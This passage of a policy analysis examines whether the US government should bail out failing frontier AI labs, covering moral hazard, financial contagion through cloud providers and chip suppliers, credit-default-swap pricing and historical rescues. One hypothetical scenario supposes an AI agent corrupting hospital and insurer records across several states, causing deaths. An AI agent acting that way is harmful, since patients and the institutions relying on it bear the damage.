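The argument is weakest where it moves from the technology to a particular company. When Congress rescued Lockheed in 1971, the company was the country's largest defence contractor. A lab would be in a similar position if defence agencies had built essential systems around its model and could not replace it quickly. The government can prevent that by using several suppliers and securing the right to run a model itself if the supplier fails. In its letter, OpenAI argued for computing power that the government could use for frontier AI when national security required it. According to PC Gamer, Altman had earlier said that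 such a reserve should benefit the government rather than private companies. The reserve would give the government less reason to rescue OpenAI, because with its own chips and a licence to run the model, it could keep its systems going without paying the lab's creditors.

### Research that benefits others

Private investors tend to underfund research when other people get much of the benefit. Schneier and Sanders (2026) apply this idea to the labs in *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*. A frontier model is expensive to train and loses its value within months, and competition from similar models keeps prices low. Its users may therefore gain far more than the lab can charge them. If investors abandon the labs for this reason, Schneier and Sanders want the government to turn the research side into public laboratories and run the data centres like water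 or power utilities. Their plan would preserve the organisations but give nothing to investors or departing executives, and staff would move to civil-service pay.

There is little sign of underfunding at the moment. Scherer notes that AI has attracted more private money, and faster, than the Apollo programme or the interstate highways did. But particular kinds of work can still get too little. Trout (2025) argues in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* that labs have reason to underinvest in safety research, because it costs a lot at the start and its results help their competitors. A bailout is a poor remedy for that, since most of the money would go to creditors and computing contracts. Grants for safety research would do more with less money, and the government could award them whether or not any lab was failing.

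There is also a tension in the case for nationalisation. Schneier and Sanders describe the best models as near-commodities, with free versions only a few months behind. If so, the public would lose little when one lab closed. Their proposal makes more sense if all the leading labs fail together, and it would then be a very large undertaking. The current administration is unlikely to try it. In October 2026 Trump ruled out nationalising the leading labs, according to Sen, in *Trump Floats Potential US Government Stake in Nvidia?*

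### A disorderly collapse

A lab's most sensitive asset is its model weights, the numbers that a model learns in training. Anyone with a copy and enough chips can run the model. Some of the lab's staff know how to build the next model and which dangerous abilities the safeguards are meant to block. If the lab stopped paying its staff, some might go to work for foreign competitors, and whoever took control of the weights might guard them badly.

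No frontier lab has gone through bankruptcy, so the argument that one could expose model weights to theft rests on reasoning alone. Still, the public has a real interest in preventing such a theft, because the harm would fall on people outside the lab. The risk may be highest before the bankruptcy filing, when managers are cutting costs and the security team is looking for other jobs. But guarding a set of files and paying a few hundred key people for several months would cost a tiny fraction of what a large lab owes. The government could pay for that and leave the rest to the bankruptcy court, if it had already decided who would have custody of the weights.

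A rescue might not keep a lab's staff. Many of them hold shares in the lab, and if those shares have become worthless, they have good reason to leave even if the government is funding the lab. If they join other American labs, their skills stay in the country.

### Whether other labs could take its place

When Sacks ruled out a bailout in November 2025, he argued that other American labs would replace one that failed. Altman agreed, writing that if one company fails, "other companies will do good work", and that OpenAI should fail if it made mistakes it couldn't fix, as PC Gamer reported.

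For this to be true, the remaining labs need comparable models, enough chips to serve the extra customers, and the money to stay in business themselves. They have comparable models for most purposes, but they may not have spare chips when the lab fails. The failed lab's data centres would still exist, though, and their owners would be looking for tenants. Leicht expects the wider economy to absorb the chips and the talent fairly easily, though at lower prices. He contrasts them with car factories, which owners can convert to other uses only at great cost. Customers would have to test their software with a different model, which is a nuisance for most companies and could take months for a hospital or a bank.

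The remaining labs may not have the money. A lab that fails through its own mistakes leaves healthy competitors behind, but its competitors will also be in trouble if lenders lose faith in AI as a whole or a recession makes credit scarce. Some labs also depend on each other. For example, xAI's parent, SpaceX, would lose one of its biggest computing customers if Anthropic failed.

The best reason to refuse the first rescue is that other labs can replace the failed one, but this reason weakens with each failure because fewer labs remain. Google or Microsoft might buy a failed lab. Scherer urges regulators to forbid such purchases, which he regards as hidden bailouts that make the biggest companies bigger. Without those buyers, however, creditors would recover less and the pressure for public money would grow.

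### What bankruptcy can and cannot preserve

Scherer argues that a lab with sound long-term prospects and a temporary shortage of cash needs no public help, because it could keep operating under Chapter 11.

A frontier lab loses value quickly when it stops spending. Its chips wear out within a decade at most, and better ones replace them sooner. A leading model falls behind within months if nobody trains its successor. To stay competitive in bankruptcy, the lab would have to borrow enough to keep training, which at Anthropic's scale would take billions of dollars every few months. Few lenders could offer that much to a bankrupt company, especially in a panic. The lab could probably keep serving its existing models, which costs Anthropic much less than training. Bankruptcy would therefore protect current users much better than the lab's place at the frontier.

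A government could lend the money for the reorganisation. This would also be a rescue, but the old owners would lose everything and the public loan would rank ahead of older debts.

### Fairness and incentives

Investors in OpenAI and Anthropic will keep nearly all the gains if the companies succeed, so it seems they should bear the losses if the companies fail. Critics on the left and right agree. In the conservative column *The AI boom has a debt problem. Washington has a bailout problem*, Horowitz says that national security must not become a "blank check" for companies that borrowed too much.

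If a war or a financial crisis elsewhere brought down a lab, its managers could reply that they were innocent victims. Scherer answers that a shock that exposes a company's weakness is different from one that creates it. A lab with huge fixed commitments chose to be fragile. Labs could also reply that they share their gains, since OpenAI has offered the public 5% of its shares, but that is far too little to compensate taxpayers if they cover most of a loss.

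The fairness argument is about who should pay, and it doesn't settle whether the lab should survive. A rescue that wiped out the shareholders and imposed losses on the lenders would satisfy the principle most of these critics hold, though they might still object to it.

The incentive argument concerns how rescuing one lab would affect the next. Scherer expects every bailout to encourage more risk-taking afterwards. This happens only if managers and lenders expect a rescue on better terms for them than bankruptcy. Leicht thinks OpenAI gains mainly from the expectation of a rescue, whether or not one comes. An investor who believes the government will step in is more willing to sign a deal today.

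### When the regulator is also an owner

Rescues often end with the government holding shares, and the Trump administration has taken shares in healthy companies too. By late 2026 it owned stakes in 41 businesses, according to a Cato Institute count reported in CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses*. Tad DeHaven, an analyst at Cato, compared the government to a referee with "a personal stake in the teams". The government could favour the companies it partly owns over their competitors. In October 2026 Trump said he might consider similar deals with OpenAI and Anthropic, Sen reported.

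Suppose a safety regulator is deciding whether to delay a new model by six months, which would cut the lab's value by 10%. If the lab were worth $852 billion, the government would lose $4.3 billion on a 5% stake, or $68 billion on an 80% stake acquired in a rescue. Officials who delayed the release would have to explain that loss. *The Doomsday Moat*, a Notes from the Circus essay criticizing OpenAI's offer, adds that a competitor who overtook the lab would also threaten a public investment.

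The government already has a financial interest in every profitable company through its 21% tax on corporate profits, so one can object that a 5% stake adds little. But the tax applies to all labs alike, while shares in one lab give officials a reason to favour it. Altman's plan for every lab to contribute 5% would remove most of that favouritism, but not the incentive to go easy on the whole industry.

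Ownership can also help a regulator. In 2025 the government took a "golden share" in U.S. Steel, which lets it veto certain corporate decisions, and it could use a similar right over an AI lab to stop a dangerous release. Whether it would do so depends on who holds office. Mueller (2026) writes in *Trump turned the government into an investor. Democrats have shopping plans, too* that progressive Democrats, looking ahead to 2028, are already considering how to use the government's stakes for their own goals.

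Chip exports offer some evidence of how the government's financial interests can affect its regulation. Since January 2026 the US government has taken a cut of about 15% to 20% from certain sales of AI chips to China, according to Mint's *‘Maybe I should do it’* (2026). Trump said he had told Nvidia's Jensen Huang that he would not allow some sales without such a cut. He linked a security decision to a payment even though the government owned no shares in Nvidia. IBTimes UK's *Trump Floats US Government Stake in NVIDIA* (2026) notes that a stake could further complicate the government's role in export controls. This is an argument against any rescue that leaves the government as a long-term owner, but a much weaker one against a loan or a rescue in which the government quickly resells its stake.

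### Why a government may break its promise to refuse

A government might accept every argument against a rescue, promise to refuse, and then pay anyway. Economists call this problem time inconsistency, which means that the best policy to announce in advance is no longer the best one when the time comes to carry it out. Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott gave a well-known example in 1977. A government that doesn't want people to build houses on a flood plain can announce that it will never build dams there, but once the houses exist, protecting them is worth the cost. People expect this, so they build the houses despite the announcement.

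Suppose a lab's collapse would cost outsiders $100 billion, and a rescue would prevent that damage but cost taxpayers $60 billion. The lab can choose a cautious plan with a 5% chance of failure or an aggressive one with a 20% chance. If its managers and lenders expect no rescue, the lab chooses the cautious plan, and the expected cost to the public is 5% of $100 billion, or $5 billion. If they expect a rescue, it chooses the aggressive plan, and the expected cost is 20% of $60 billion, or $12 billion. The government therefore wants everyone to believe that it will refuse a rescue. But if the lab does fail, paying $60 billion is better than suffering $100 billion of damage. The managers know this, so they don't believe the government will refuse.

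A government that expects other labs to seek bailouts in the future has one more reason to refuse, because refusing would show them that they can't count on a rescue. But the benefit would come years later, perhaps under another president, while a collapse would do damage immediately.

The Hungarian economist János Kornai studied what happens when rescues become routine. A firm has a hard budget constraint if it must close when its spending exceeds its income. Its constraint is soft if it can expect the state to cover the difference through subsidies, tax relief or cheap credit. Kornai found soft constraints in the state-owned factories of socialist Hungary, where managers paid less attention to costs and more to their relations with officials. They also wanted to invest without limit, because they would not suffer if the investment failed.

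The AI Now Institute's *Reject the Bailout for AI Firms* argues that the US government has already started bailing out the AI industry through measures such as tax credits, direct investments and faster government adoption of AI. But the institute defines a bailout as something that prevents a collapse, and no leading lab is close to collapse. A better test, based on Kornai's concept, is whether support grows when a lab's finances get worse. Most support so far has come while the industry was expanding. A rise in government contracts for a lab that was losing customers would be a much clearer warning than the support given so far, though it would be easier to miss than an emergency vote in Congress.

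### What would make a refusal believable

In the example above, the government pays because $60 billion is less than $100 billion. If something makes paying cost more than refusing, people will believe the government when it says it will refuse.

A lab's collapse would do less damage if other labs could take over its customers and chips. If outsiders would then lose only $40 billion, no sensible government would spend $60 billion on a rescue. A quick bankruptcy procedure and a plan for the lab's model weights would have a similar effect. These measures work better than promises not to rescue labs because they give officials less reason to attempt a rescue when a lab is failing.

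Voter anger makes a rescue politically riskier. The American Prospect cites a Pew survey in which opposition to the 2008 bank bailouts exceeded support by 33 percentage points, even when the question described the money as a loan. It also cites Nate Silver's 2010 finding that Democrats who had voted for the second half of the bailout money did worse at the polls. AI companies are unpopular, and Leicht thinks no shrewd politician would want to be on record as supporting AI when the market would not.

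But anger is an unreliable deterrent. In the Pew survey, 47% of respondents wrongly believed that the bank bailout began under Obama, when in fact George W. Bush signed it. A president about to leave office may reasonably expect voters to blame the next one. A tax credit or an unnecessary contract also attracts less attention than a cheque, so public hostility may change the form of a rescue without preventing it.

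Congress could try to rule out bailouts by law. *No More Bailouts*, from PERI, an economics institute at the University of Massachusetts, proposes requiring failing AI companies and their creditors to go through bankruptcy without public money. A later Congress could repeal such a law during a crisis, but it would have to vote publicly, which takes time and leaves a record.

### Trout's two conditions and the effect of a backlash

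Most of these arguments assume a commercial failure. Trout, who works for a company that insures AI, asks when labs would take too little care because they expect the government to help after a disaster. He calls this charity hazard, and he thinks it would need at least two conditions to arise in frontier AI. The risks must be large enough for a disaster to trigger an emergency government response. People must also see the industry as so important to the economy or national security that the government would be willing, or forced, to prop it up afterward.

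Trout considers the first condition met until researchers can rule out more of the catastrophes that experts warn about, such as an AI agent that disables critical infrastructure. He thinks the second is increasingly likely to be met, because administrations of both parties now treat AI as vital. But the second condition concerns the industry, and a government could protect the industry while letting the company that caused the catastrophe fail. A lab with close competitors therefore has less reason to expect a rescue than the industry does.

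Besides compensating victims, the government might pay for the emergency response or offer the lab favourable loans and contracts afterwards. Trout looked briefly at the Deepwater Horizon oil spill of 2010 and found that this kind of help was quite limited. The companies responsible relied on government emergency services and funds, but the government got its money back.

Trout also argues that a public backlash makes a rescue less likely. After the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, public hostility and tougher regulation damaged the American nuclear industry's profits and slowed its growth. If people expect AI companies to be treated this way after a disaster, they should consider a bailout less likely. Trout rightly says only that a backlash and a bailout exclude each other "to an extent", since a government could tighten the rules for every lab and still keep one of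 them alive because hospitals depend on its software. A backlash also punishes careful labs along with the careless one. Each lab therefore bears only part of the losses its own accident would cause, so the threat of a backlash gives it less reason to prevent accidents than having to pay for the damage would.

### A lab that runs out of money

A hypothetical independent lab has $20 billion in cash and $100 billion of computing bills due over the next two years. Its models are good and its customers are loyal, but sales have grown half as fast as planned and investors have stopped buying its shares. Its competitors are financially healthy.

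The government should refuse to pay the lab's debts, and probably would. Customers can switch to another provider or wait for a reorganisation, and a court can let the lab drop contracts it cannot afford. Lenders and suppliers would lose money they had agreed to risk. Public spending to guard the model weights, and to support any defence system that depends on the lab, would be worthwhile and fairly cheap.

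If lenders abandoned every lab in the same month, competitors couldn't take over the failing labs because they would also be short of cash, and nobody would finance a reorganisation. Government loans to reorganise the labs in bankruptcy, together with help for insurers and pension funds, would still be better than protecting the shareholders. But officials under pressure would be much more likely to choose whatever was quickest. The labs and their lenders know this, which gives them a reason to take the same risks as everyone else, since a government can refuse one company more easily than a whole industry.

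### A solvent lab whose model causes a disaster

A second lab has $130 billion in cash and can easily pay its bills. One of its agents, working for ordinary customers, corrupts the records of hospitals and insurers across several states. Patients die, and repairs take months. The government would certainly respond, since it cannot leave hospitals without records, and it would probably pay victims before a court decided who was responsible.

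If the damage came to $50 billion, the lab could pay for all of it, and the government should collect the full amount. Victims would get help quickly, and the lab would still bear the cost of its mistake. The danger is a covert bailout, such as a cap on claims or a generous contract to keep an important supplier going.

At $300 billion the lab would be insolvent, and there would be arguments both for and against a rescue. The fairness argument against rescuing the owners is stronger than in the commercial case, because the victims never agreed to the risk. Other labs may be less able to step in, since their models might have the same flaw and customers might stop trusting all of them. The National Memo's *The Big Whine* predicts that lawsuits after such an accident would bankrupt the lab responsible and probably its competitors too. The government might also need the lab's engineers to find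 the fault and shut down the remaining copies of the agent. That would be a good reason to keep them at work for a few months, but not to preserve the shareholders' investment.

Public anger would make an open rescue of the owners very unlikely. It would be less of an obstacle to a general limit on liability, which the surviving labs could request by arguing that one more such judgment would destroy the industry. Of all the forms of help in the two cases, that limit would most weaken the labs' incentive to prevent the next accident.

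## What exposures and market prices show about contagion and the cost of capital

The economic argument for a rescue depends on who would lose money if a lab stopped paying its bills and how far the losses would spread. Company filings and central banks' financial stability reports from late 2026 provide some of this information. The interest rates that AI companies pay are also some evidence of whether lenders expect the government to step in.

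### The cloud companies lose first

If OpenAI stopped paying for its computing power, the companies that rent chips and buildings to it would lose money first. Most of them borrowed to build, and they would still owe their lenders and landlords.

CoreWeave, a "neocloud" whose main business is renting out chips for AI, is one of the most fragile of these companies. OpenAI has committed to pay it about $22 billion over the next few years, according to The Daily Upside's *Is CoreWeave's Tapestry of Debt Unraveling?* At the end of June 2026, CoreWeave had $35.1 billion of debt and $16.5 billion of lease liabilities, according to ABC Money's *CoreWeave Credit Default Swaps Hit Record 1,038bp* (2026). Its chief executive, Mike Intrator, says its orders more than cover its debts. Deutsche Bank estimates the orders at over $100 billion, about two-thirds of them from customers with good credit ratings,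 according to UA.News' *CoreWeave CDS spreads exceeded 1,000 bps*.

A default by OpenAI would therefore remove roughly a fifth of CoreWeave's orders. The remaining orders would still exceed its debts on paper, but they are revenue, not profit, and CoreWeave has to pay for chips and power to fulfil them. It would also be looking for new customers just after one of the industry's largest had failed.

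Oracle is much larger, but it has borrowed $169 billion, according to the Greek news site Enikos. It has also agreed to rent data centres that other companies are building. About 20 banks arranged a construction loan of roughly $18 billion for one of these, a campus in New Mexico, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Morgan Stanley warns Oracle its credit protection nearing record high* (2025). The campus is part of Stargate, Oracle's building programme with OpenAI and the Japanese investor SoftBank. If OpenAI stopped paying Oracle, Oracle would still owe rent on the campus, and the banks would be at risk only if Oracle failed too.

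The largest cloud companies, such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft, could cover a lab's unpaid bills with income from their other businesses. A default by the lab would hurt their profits and share prices long before it threatened their lenders.

### What Nvidia has promised

Chip suppliers would lose money next. Nvidia's guarantees could cost it at most $118 billion, and up to $105 billion of that is for one campus in Ohio, according to ABC Color's *Nvidia no ha efectuado pagos por sus garantías y eleva sus compromisos* (2026). The developer SB Energy is building the campus, and OpenAI will rent it on 20-year leases. By mid-November 2026, Nvidia had paid nothing under its guarantees.

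Nvidia's Ohio guarantees cover nine buildings, and each guarantee takes effect only when its building is ready for use. Nvidia expects the first to take effect in its 2029 fiscal year, which begins on 31 January 2028. Its exposure then rises as more buildings open and falls as OpenAI pays its rent. If OpenAI ran out of money in 2027, Nvidia would owe nothing under these guarantees, and the financiers of the unfinished buildings could not claim under them.

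The guarantees are also narrower than a promise to pay OpenAI's bills, because they cover the value of the data centres and not the rent (Dina 2026, *Nvidia's $105bn Ohio guarantee covers buildings, not OpenAI*). If OpenAI defaulted and a building were worth less than the guaranteed amount, Nvidia would make up the difference. Under the signed contract for the first building, which Perera (2026) examines in *Who Pays First*, the landlord has to give notice, allow the tenant time to put things right and let Nvidia check the claim before Nvidia pays. The landlord can also sell the building and keep the right to Nvidia's money, which would leave the new owner and its bank with a failed tenant and no guarantee.

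Some of Nvidia's other guarantees do cover rent. Nvidia said in a filing for its July quarter that it had guaranteed data-centre leases for some AI cloud companies in case they defaulted, according to Observer's *Nvidia’s Colette Kress Signals the End of No-Strings A.I. Financing* (2026).

Nvidia earned $65.3 billion in the three months to late October. At that rate, it could pay the full $105 billion from less than two quarters' profit, but its profit would fall in the same crisis. It has also promised to buy $390 billion of memory and other supplies, with $272 billion due by the end of January 2028, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*. Those purchases are a greater danger to Nvidia than the guarantees, because if AI companies stopped ordering chips, it would still owe its suppliers for parts it couldn't sell.

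On 17 November Colette Kress, then Nvidia's interim chief executive, said the company would keep supporting neoclouds but choose them more carefully. CoreWeave's shares rose 9% overnight, and those of its competitors Nebius and IREN rose more than 10%, according to Asianet Newsable's *Nvidia Signals AI Financing Flywheel Will Continue, But ‘Disciplined’*. Investors evidently value Nvidia's support, but the company also announced record sales that evening, which would have lifted the shares anyway.

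### Circular financing

If a customer fails, a supplier that has invested in it can lose both its investment and future orders, and must pay any guarantee it gave. Realtid's *IMF* reports that the International Monetary Fund (IMF) counted 14 deals of this kind announced since 2023. Investors, mainly hyperscalers, put about $300 billion of equity into financially weaker AI companies, and the deals also involved $650 billion of debt. In return, the investors got promises of $1.4 trillion in future revenue.

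The European Central Bank's *Financial Stability Review* (2026) warns that circular deals also make it hard to judge the underlying demand for AI. A lender looking at a cloud company's order book cannot easily tell which orders would survive if investors stopped funding the customers. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) calls AI financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque" and concludes that stress in one area is increasingly likely to spread to another.

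Much of the exposure consists of long-term commitments, such as leases that have not started, which accounting rules keep off balance sheets. The ECB estimates that the big technology companies had over $4 trillion of these commitments in mid-2026, far more than their recorded debts, according to Realtid's *ECB varnar för ny kreditrisk*. One company's commitment is often another's expected income, so a lab's failure could hurt companies whose balance sheets show no exposure to it.

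### Lenders, pension funds and shareholders

If the cloud companies and suppliers could not absorb the loss, it would reach their lenders. Adrian (2026), of the IMF, said some of the largest technology companies were financing about half of their AI investment in credit markets. He warned that the loans may last longer than the chips and data centres they pay for. Five-year-old chips that a lender seized from a bankrupt cloud company would be worth much less than the remaining debt.

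Many of the lenders are private credit funds, which make privately negotiated loans outside the banking system. Morgan Stanley expects them to finance about $700 billion of data-centre construction between 2026 and 2028, according to The Tribune's *Bank of England says AI investment boom raises financial risks*. Social Europe's *After the AI Bubble Bursts* notes that most of the money in these funds comes from pension funds, insurers and university endowments, and that banks also lend to them. Pension funds and insurers also buy technology companies' bonds directly. AI-related debt makes up about 7% of the main indexes of highly rated US corporate bonds, according to Dolan (2026) in *US hyperscalers’ euro thirst*, so bond funds that track these indexes hold some of it automatically.

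A single pension fund may own shares in a failed lab and its suppliers, and also have money in a fund that lent to the lab's landlord. According to the ECB, American technology and AI companies make up 16% to 26% of the shares that euro area investment funds, insurers and similar institutions hold. If those shares halved in value and nothing else changed, the institutions' share portfolios would lose 8% to 13%. That would hurt savers, but it would not by itself make a pension fund insolvent.

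Other AI borrowers could suffer within days. Business Standard's *AI firms' $4 trillion exposure amplifies global market risks* (2026) reports that the Bank of England noted that trouble at one company can affect financing for similar projects, and that some private credit funds were already choosing their data-centre deals more carefully. A healthy lab could find nobody to finance its next data centre, even if it had never done business with the lab that failed.

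### Banks in 2008, shareholders in 2000

In 2008 banks held large amounts of mortgage debt and financed much of it with loans that they had to renew every few days or weeks. When lenders became worried and stopped renewing them, the banks ran out of cash. The dot-com crash of 2000 to 2002 erased about $5 trillion from the value of companies on the Nasdaq exchange, roughly half of annual US output. A mild recession followed, but no banking crisis, because shareholders bore most of the losses and could not demand their money back.

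Banks' known exposure to AI is small so far. UA.News' *ECB warns of AI borrowing and public debt risks in euro area* reports that euro area banks had committed €24.3 billion to 165 companies in the AI supply chain by June 2026, of which the companies had not yet drawn €11 billion. These banks have tens of trillions of euros in assets. The figure excludes American banks, though. Loans for just three Oracle data-centre sites came to about $56 billion in late 2025. The ECB concludes that a fall in AI asset prices would not materially harm banks but could affect them through the funds and insurers they deal with.

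The IMF tested banks against a scenario in which an AI slowdown and trouble in bond markets cause a recession. Banks as a whole had enough capital to withstand it, according to Lianhe Zaobao's *IMF警告全球金融风险升高 AI市场调整与网络攻击成隐忧*. But banks with 22% of the industry's assets were weak under this scenario, up from 18% in the test a year earlier.

The total amount of debt is less reassuring. Risky "subprime" mortgages came to $1.5 trillion in 2006, or 10.9% of US output. According to the Catalan newspaper Ara, the ECB compared them with the whole US private credit market, which is now about as large in dollars but half as large relative to the economy. The ECB also noted that private credit funds borrow little themselves and that investors have committed most of their money for long periods, so they cannot all withdraw at once. AI is only part of that market, but AI companies also borrow elsewhere.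 Enikos puts the total debt of companies in the AI supply chain at over $3 trillion, or close to a tenth of US output, which is not far below subprime's share. But companies such as Microsoft and Alphabet, Google's parent, owe much of that debt, and unlike subprime borrowers, they have other income and could repay it even if AI disappointed.

The comparison with 2000 holds up well for shareholders. ECB staff expected American companies to raise about $212 billion by listing their shares in 2026, up from $44 billion in 2025, which would exceed the dot-com peak relative to the size of the economy. The fall in Nvidia's shares in November 2026 was a small test of how a crash might spread. The main share indexes were down only 4% to 6% over three months, with limited effects on other markets, according to The Business Times' *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges*.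 Trump's intervention cut the test short by reversing most of the fall.

The figures therefore support the comparison with 2000 more than the one with 2008, but less clearly than a year earlier. In October 2025 the IMF's chief economist, Pierre-Olivier Gourinchas, argued that a fall in AI shares need not spread because companies had paid for the boom mainly with equity. *Financing the AI boom*, a January 2026 bulletin from the Bank for International Settlements, still called the risks to financial stability moderate. By October hyperscalers accounted for 10% of the world's new investment-grade bonds, up from under 1% in 2024, according to The Business Times' *IMF cites AI slowdown, spiking yields as looming global market risks*.

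One lab's default would probably not cause a banking crisis, so the reason for rescuing banks in 2008 does not apply.

### Reading the prices of CoreWeave's and Oracle's debt

A credit default swap is a contract that pays if a borrower defaults. The buyer pays a yearly price, called the spread, which traders measure in basis points, or hundredths of a percentage point. On 15 October 2026 five-year protection on Oracle's debt cost a record 288 basis points, or $2.88 a year for every $100 insured, as Westbrook, in *Cost of AI default insurance spikes as data centre confidence wobbles*, reported. For CoreWeave the figure was about 1,038. (Different data providers gave figures up to 1,194.5 that day, because dealers trade these contracts privately and quote different prices.)

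The spread roughly equals the yearly chance of default multiplied by the share of the debt that lenders would lose. If lenders expect to lose 60% in a default, a common assumption, dividing the spread by 0.6 gives the rough yearly chance of default.

| Company | Five-year spread, 15 October 2026 | Implied chance of default in a year | Implied chance over five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle | 288 basis points | 4.8% | 22% |
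| SoftBank | 424 basis points | 7.1% | 31% |
| CoreWeave | 1,038 basis points | 17.3% | 61% |

CoreWeave's bond due in 2031 yielded up to 15.78% a year when the US government was paying 5.19% on ten-year debt. The gap of 10.6 percentage points is close to the price of the swap.

The true chances of default are probably lower than those in the table, because sellers of protection charge extra for a risk that would hit them when markets are already falling. Banks that lend to build Oracle's data centres also push up the price of Oracle swaps by buying them to reduce their own risk. Morgan Stanley thought in November 2025 that this hedging might be the main reason for the recent surge in trading. Other investors buy the swaps as general insurance against an AI slump without expecting Oracle to default, according to Mint's *A Hedge Against AI Crash Emerges as Oracle CDS Market Explodes*. Even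 so, Oracle's spread has more than doubled from 125 basis points in late November 2025 and is well above the 198 it reached in 2008.

If lenders were sure that the government would repay CoreWeave's debts, protection on them would cost almost nothing, however badly the company was doing. A spread above 1,000 basis points shows that lenders aren't sure of a rescue, though they may still think one is possible. A 17.3% yearly chance of loss could mean a 17.3% chance of failure with no chance of rescue, or a 34.6% chance of failure with a 50% chance that the government would then cover the lenders.

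CoreWeave isn't a lab, and the government might rescue a lab without rescuing CoreWeave. But a rescue that kept OpenAI paying CoreWeave would protect CoreWeave's income too, so a strong belief in such a rescue should have lowered CoreWeave's borrowing costs. Nvidia has already promised that, until April 2032, it will buy any computing capacity CoreWeave can't sell, and that wasn't enough to reassure lenders either.

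### Measuring an expected rescue

*The Decline of Too Big to Fail*, by Antje Berndt, Darrell Duffie and Yichao Zhu, studies this problem for banks. It uses the fact that a rescue usually protects a bank's lenders much better than its shareholders. The paper first estimates how close each large US bank was to insolvency, using its share price and balance sheet, and then looks at what lenders charged the bank at a given level of risk. If lenders charge less than that risk would justify, they probably expect a rescue.

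Suppose a bank has a 2% yearly chance of failure, and its lenders would lose 60% of their money without a rescue. They should charge 1.2 percentage points for the risk. If they charge only 0.6, they are behaving as if the chance of a rescue were 50%. (This assumes that the 2% is right and ignores the extra return lenders want for bearing risk.) Berndt, Duffie and Zhu found that lenders charged large banks much more for the same measured risk after the investment bank Lehman Brothers failed in September 2008 than before, so they apparently expected rescues much less. A comparison over time is more reliable than an estimate for a single date, because some errors in measuring risk affect both periods equally and cancel out.

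In *Too-Systemic-to-Fail*, Bryan Kelly, Hanno Lustig and Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh instead used put options, which insure their owner against a share price falling below an agreed level. They found that during the financial crisis, insurance against a crash in bank shares as a group was surprisingly cheap compared with insurance on each bank separately, and concluded that investors expected the government to protect the banking industry as a whole while letting individual banks fail. Investors might come to expect the same for AI labs.

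Neither method works well for labs yet. OpenAI has no listed shares, so researchers can't use share prices to estimate its distance from insolvency. Anthropic's shares began trading only on 19 November 2026, and its own main debts have no public market price. A researcher could study the debt of the companies that own its data centres, but would have to separate the effect of private guarantees, such as Broadcom's, from any effect of an expected public rescue. Researchers could also compare large banks with thousands of small ones, but the frontier labs have no small competitors with traded debt.

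Hyperscaler bonds offer a rough substitute. A borrower with an implicit guarantee should pay less to borrow than other companies with similar finances. But the ECB found that spreads on hyperscaler bonds had widened compared with those of companies with the same credit rating, especially for long-term bonds. Investors may think the ratings are too generous, or they may want higher yields for absorbing so many new bonds. If lenders expect the government to support AI companies, that expectation is too weak to outweigh these effects.

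A sharper test would measure how swap prices move in the hours after an official statement about bailouts. If CoreWeave's spread fell after a hint of federal support, with no other news that day, that would be direct evidence that lenders care about a rescue.

### What a guarantee on $100 billion of debt is worth

If a lab owes $100 billion, has a 5% chance of defaulting in any year, and would repay only 40% if it did, the expected loss is 5% of $60 billion, or $3 billion a year. The 5% chance is close to the one implied by Oracle's swap price in October, so the example is fairly realistic for a large borrower with uncertain revenue.

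Without a guarantee, the lender has to charge about three percentage points above the government's own borrowing rate to break even. A full, free guarantee saves the lab about $3 billion a year and gives taxpayers an expected cost of the same size. Charging the lab $3 billion a year for the guarantee would eliminate the expected subsidy. But if the guarantee led the lab to take risks that pushed its yearly chance of default to 8%, the expected cost would rise to $4.8 billion a year.

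An implicit guarantee is worth only part of what a full guarantee would be. If lenders think the government would cover them in one default out of five, they expect to lose $2.4 billion a year instead of $3 billion. A believable promise never to rescue the lab would then add $600 million a year to its interest bill. Labs therefore do gain from talk of a bailout, but only moderately unless lenders are fairly confident of a rescue.

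### Less money for the next training run

In early 2026, Anthropic was spending at a rate of about $12 billion a year on computing for research, training and internal use. For a lab of that size, $3 billion of extra interest would equal about a quarter of that spending.

The effect on how much a lab can borrow is larger. Suppose a lab can afford $10 billion a year in interest. It could borrow $193 billion at the government's rate of about 5.2%, but only $122 billion at 8.2%. The $71 billion difference might have paid for the data centres needed for the next generation of models. The lab could instead sell shares, train a smaller model, or wait until its revenue grew.

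When the risk of default is high enough, lenders may refuse to lend at any interest rate. Higher interest makes default more likely, which makes lenders ask for still more. At CoreWeave's October yield of 15.78%, the interest on $100 billion would be nearly $16 billion a year, and few lenders would believe that a loss-making lab could pay it. A lab in that position cannot borrow at all, so a guarantee would help it much more than the $3 billion in the example suggests.

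The lack of a backstop most hurts independent, loss-making labs with large commitments, and OpenAI fits that description best. Anthropic depends less on debt, but its landlords' borrowing costs will affect the rent in its future contracts. Google DeepMind has a parent that investors still regard as a safe borrower. xAI's parent, SpaceX, raised $32 billion of debt for access to chips in November 2026, which few independent labs could match. A small new lab funded by investors would gain little from a loan guarantee because hardly anyone would lend to it.

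No lab has a federal guarantee now, so refusing to grant one would leave the labs' financing costs roughly unchanged. But private support may not last. If Nvidia and other suppliers guaranteed fewer loans, neoclouds would pay more to build data centers, and the labs that rent from them would have a stronger reason to ask the federal government for guarantees instead.

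## Past rescues and the legal powers behind them

No government has had to decide whether to rescue a frontier lab, but several have faced that decision with other large companies. Those cases are the best available evidence of when officials step in and who pays. Congress has since narrowed some of the laws used in them.

### Eight rescues

Seven of the rescues in the table are American and one is British. TARP (the Troubled Asset Relief Program) was a $700 billion fund that Congress created in October 2008. Warrants are rights to buy shares later at a fixed price.

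| Company | The trouble | Legal authority | Public support | Who else bore losses | Result for taxpayers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lockheed, 1971 | Overspending on a new airliner, then the failure of its engine supplier | New act of Congress | $250 million of loan guarantees | Shareholders went without dividends, and banks eased their terms | No loss |
| Chrysler, 1979–80 | Poor sales and heavy losses | New act of Congress | $1.2 billion of loan guarantees | Workers, banks, suppliers and dealers | $311 million from warrants |
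| Airlines, 2001 | Attacks of 11 September | New act of Congress | $5 billion of grants, up to $10 billion of guarantees, a limit on liability and a fund for victims | Shareholders of airlines that went bankrupt anyway | Cost of about $12 billion, including $7 billion for victims |
| Airlines, 2020–21 | Pandemic | Three new acts of Congress | About $59 billion for wages, plus loans | Almost nobody | Cost of more than $40 billion |
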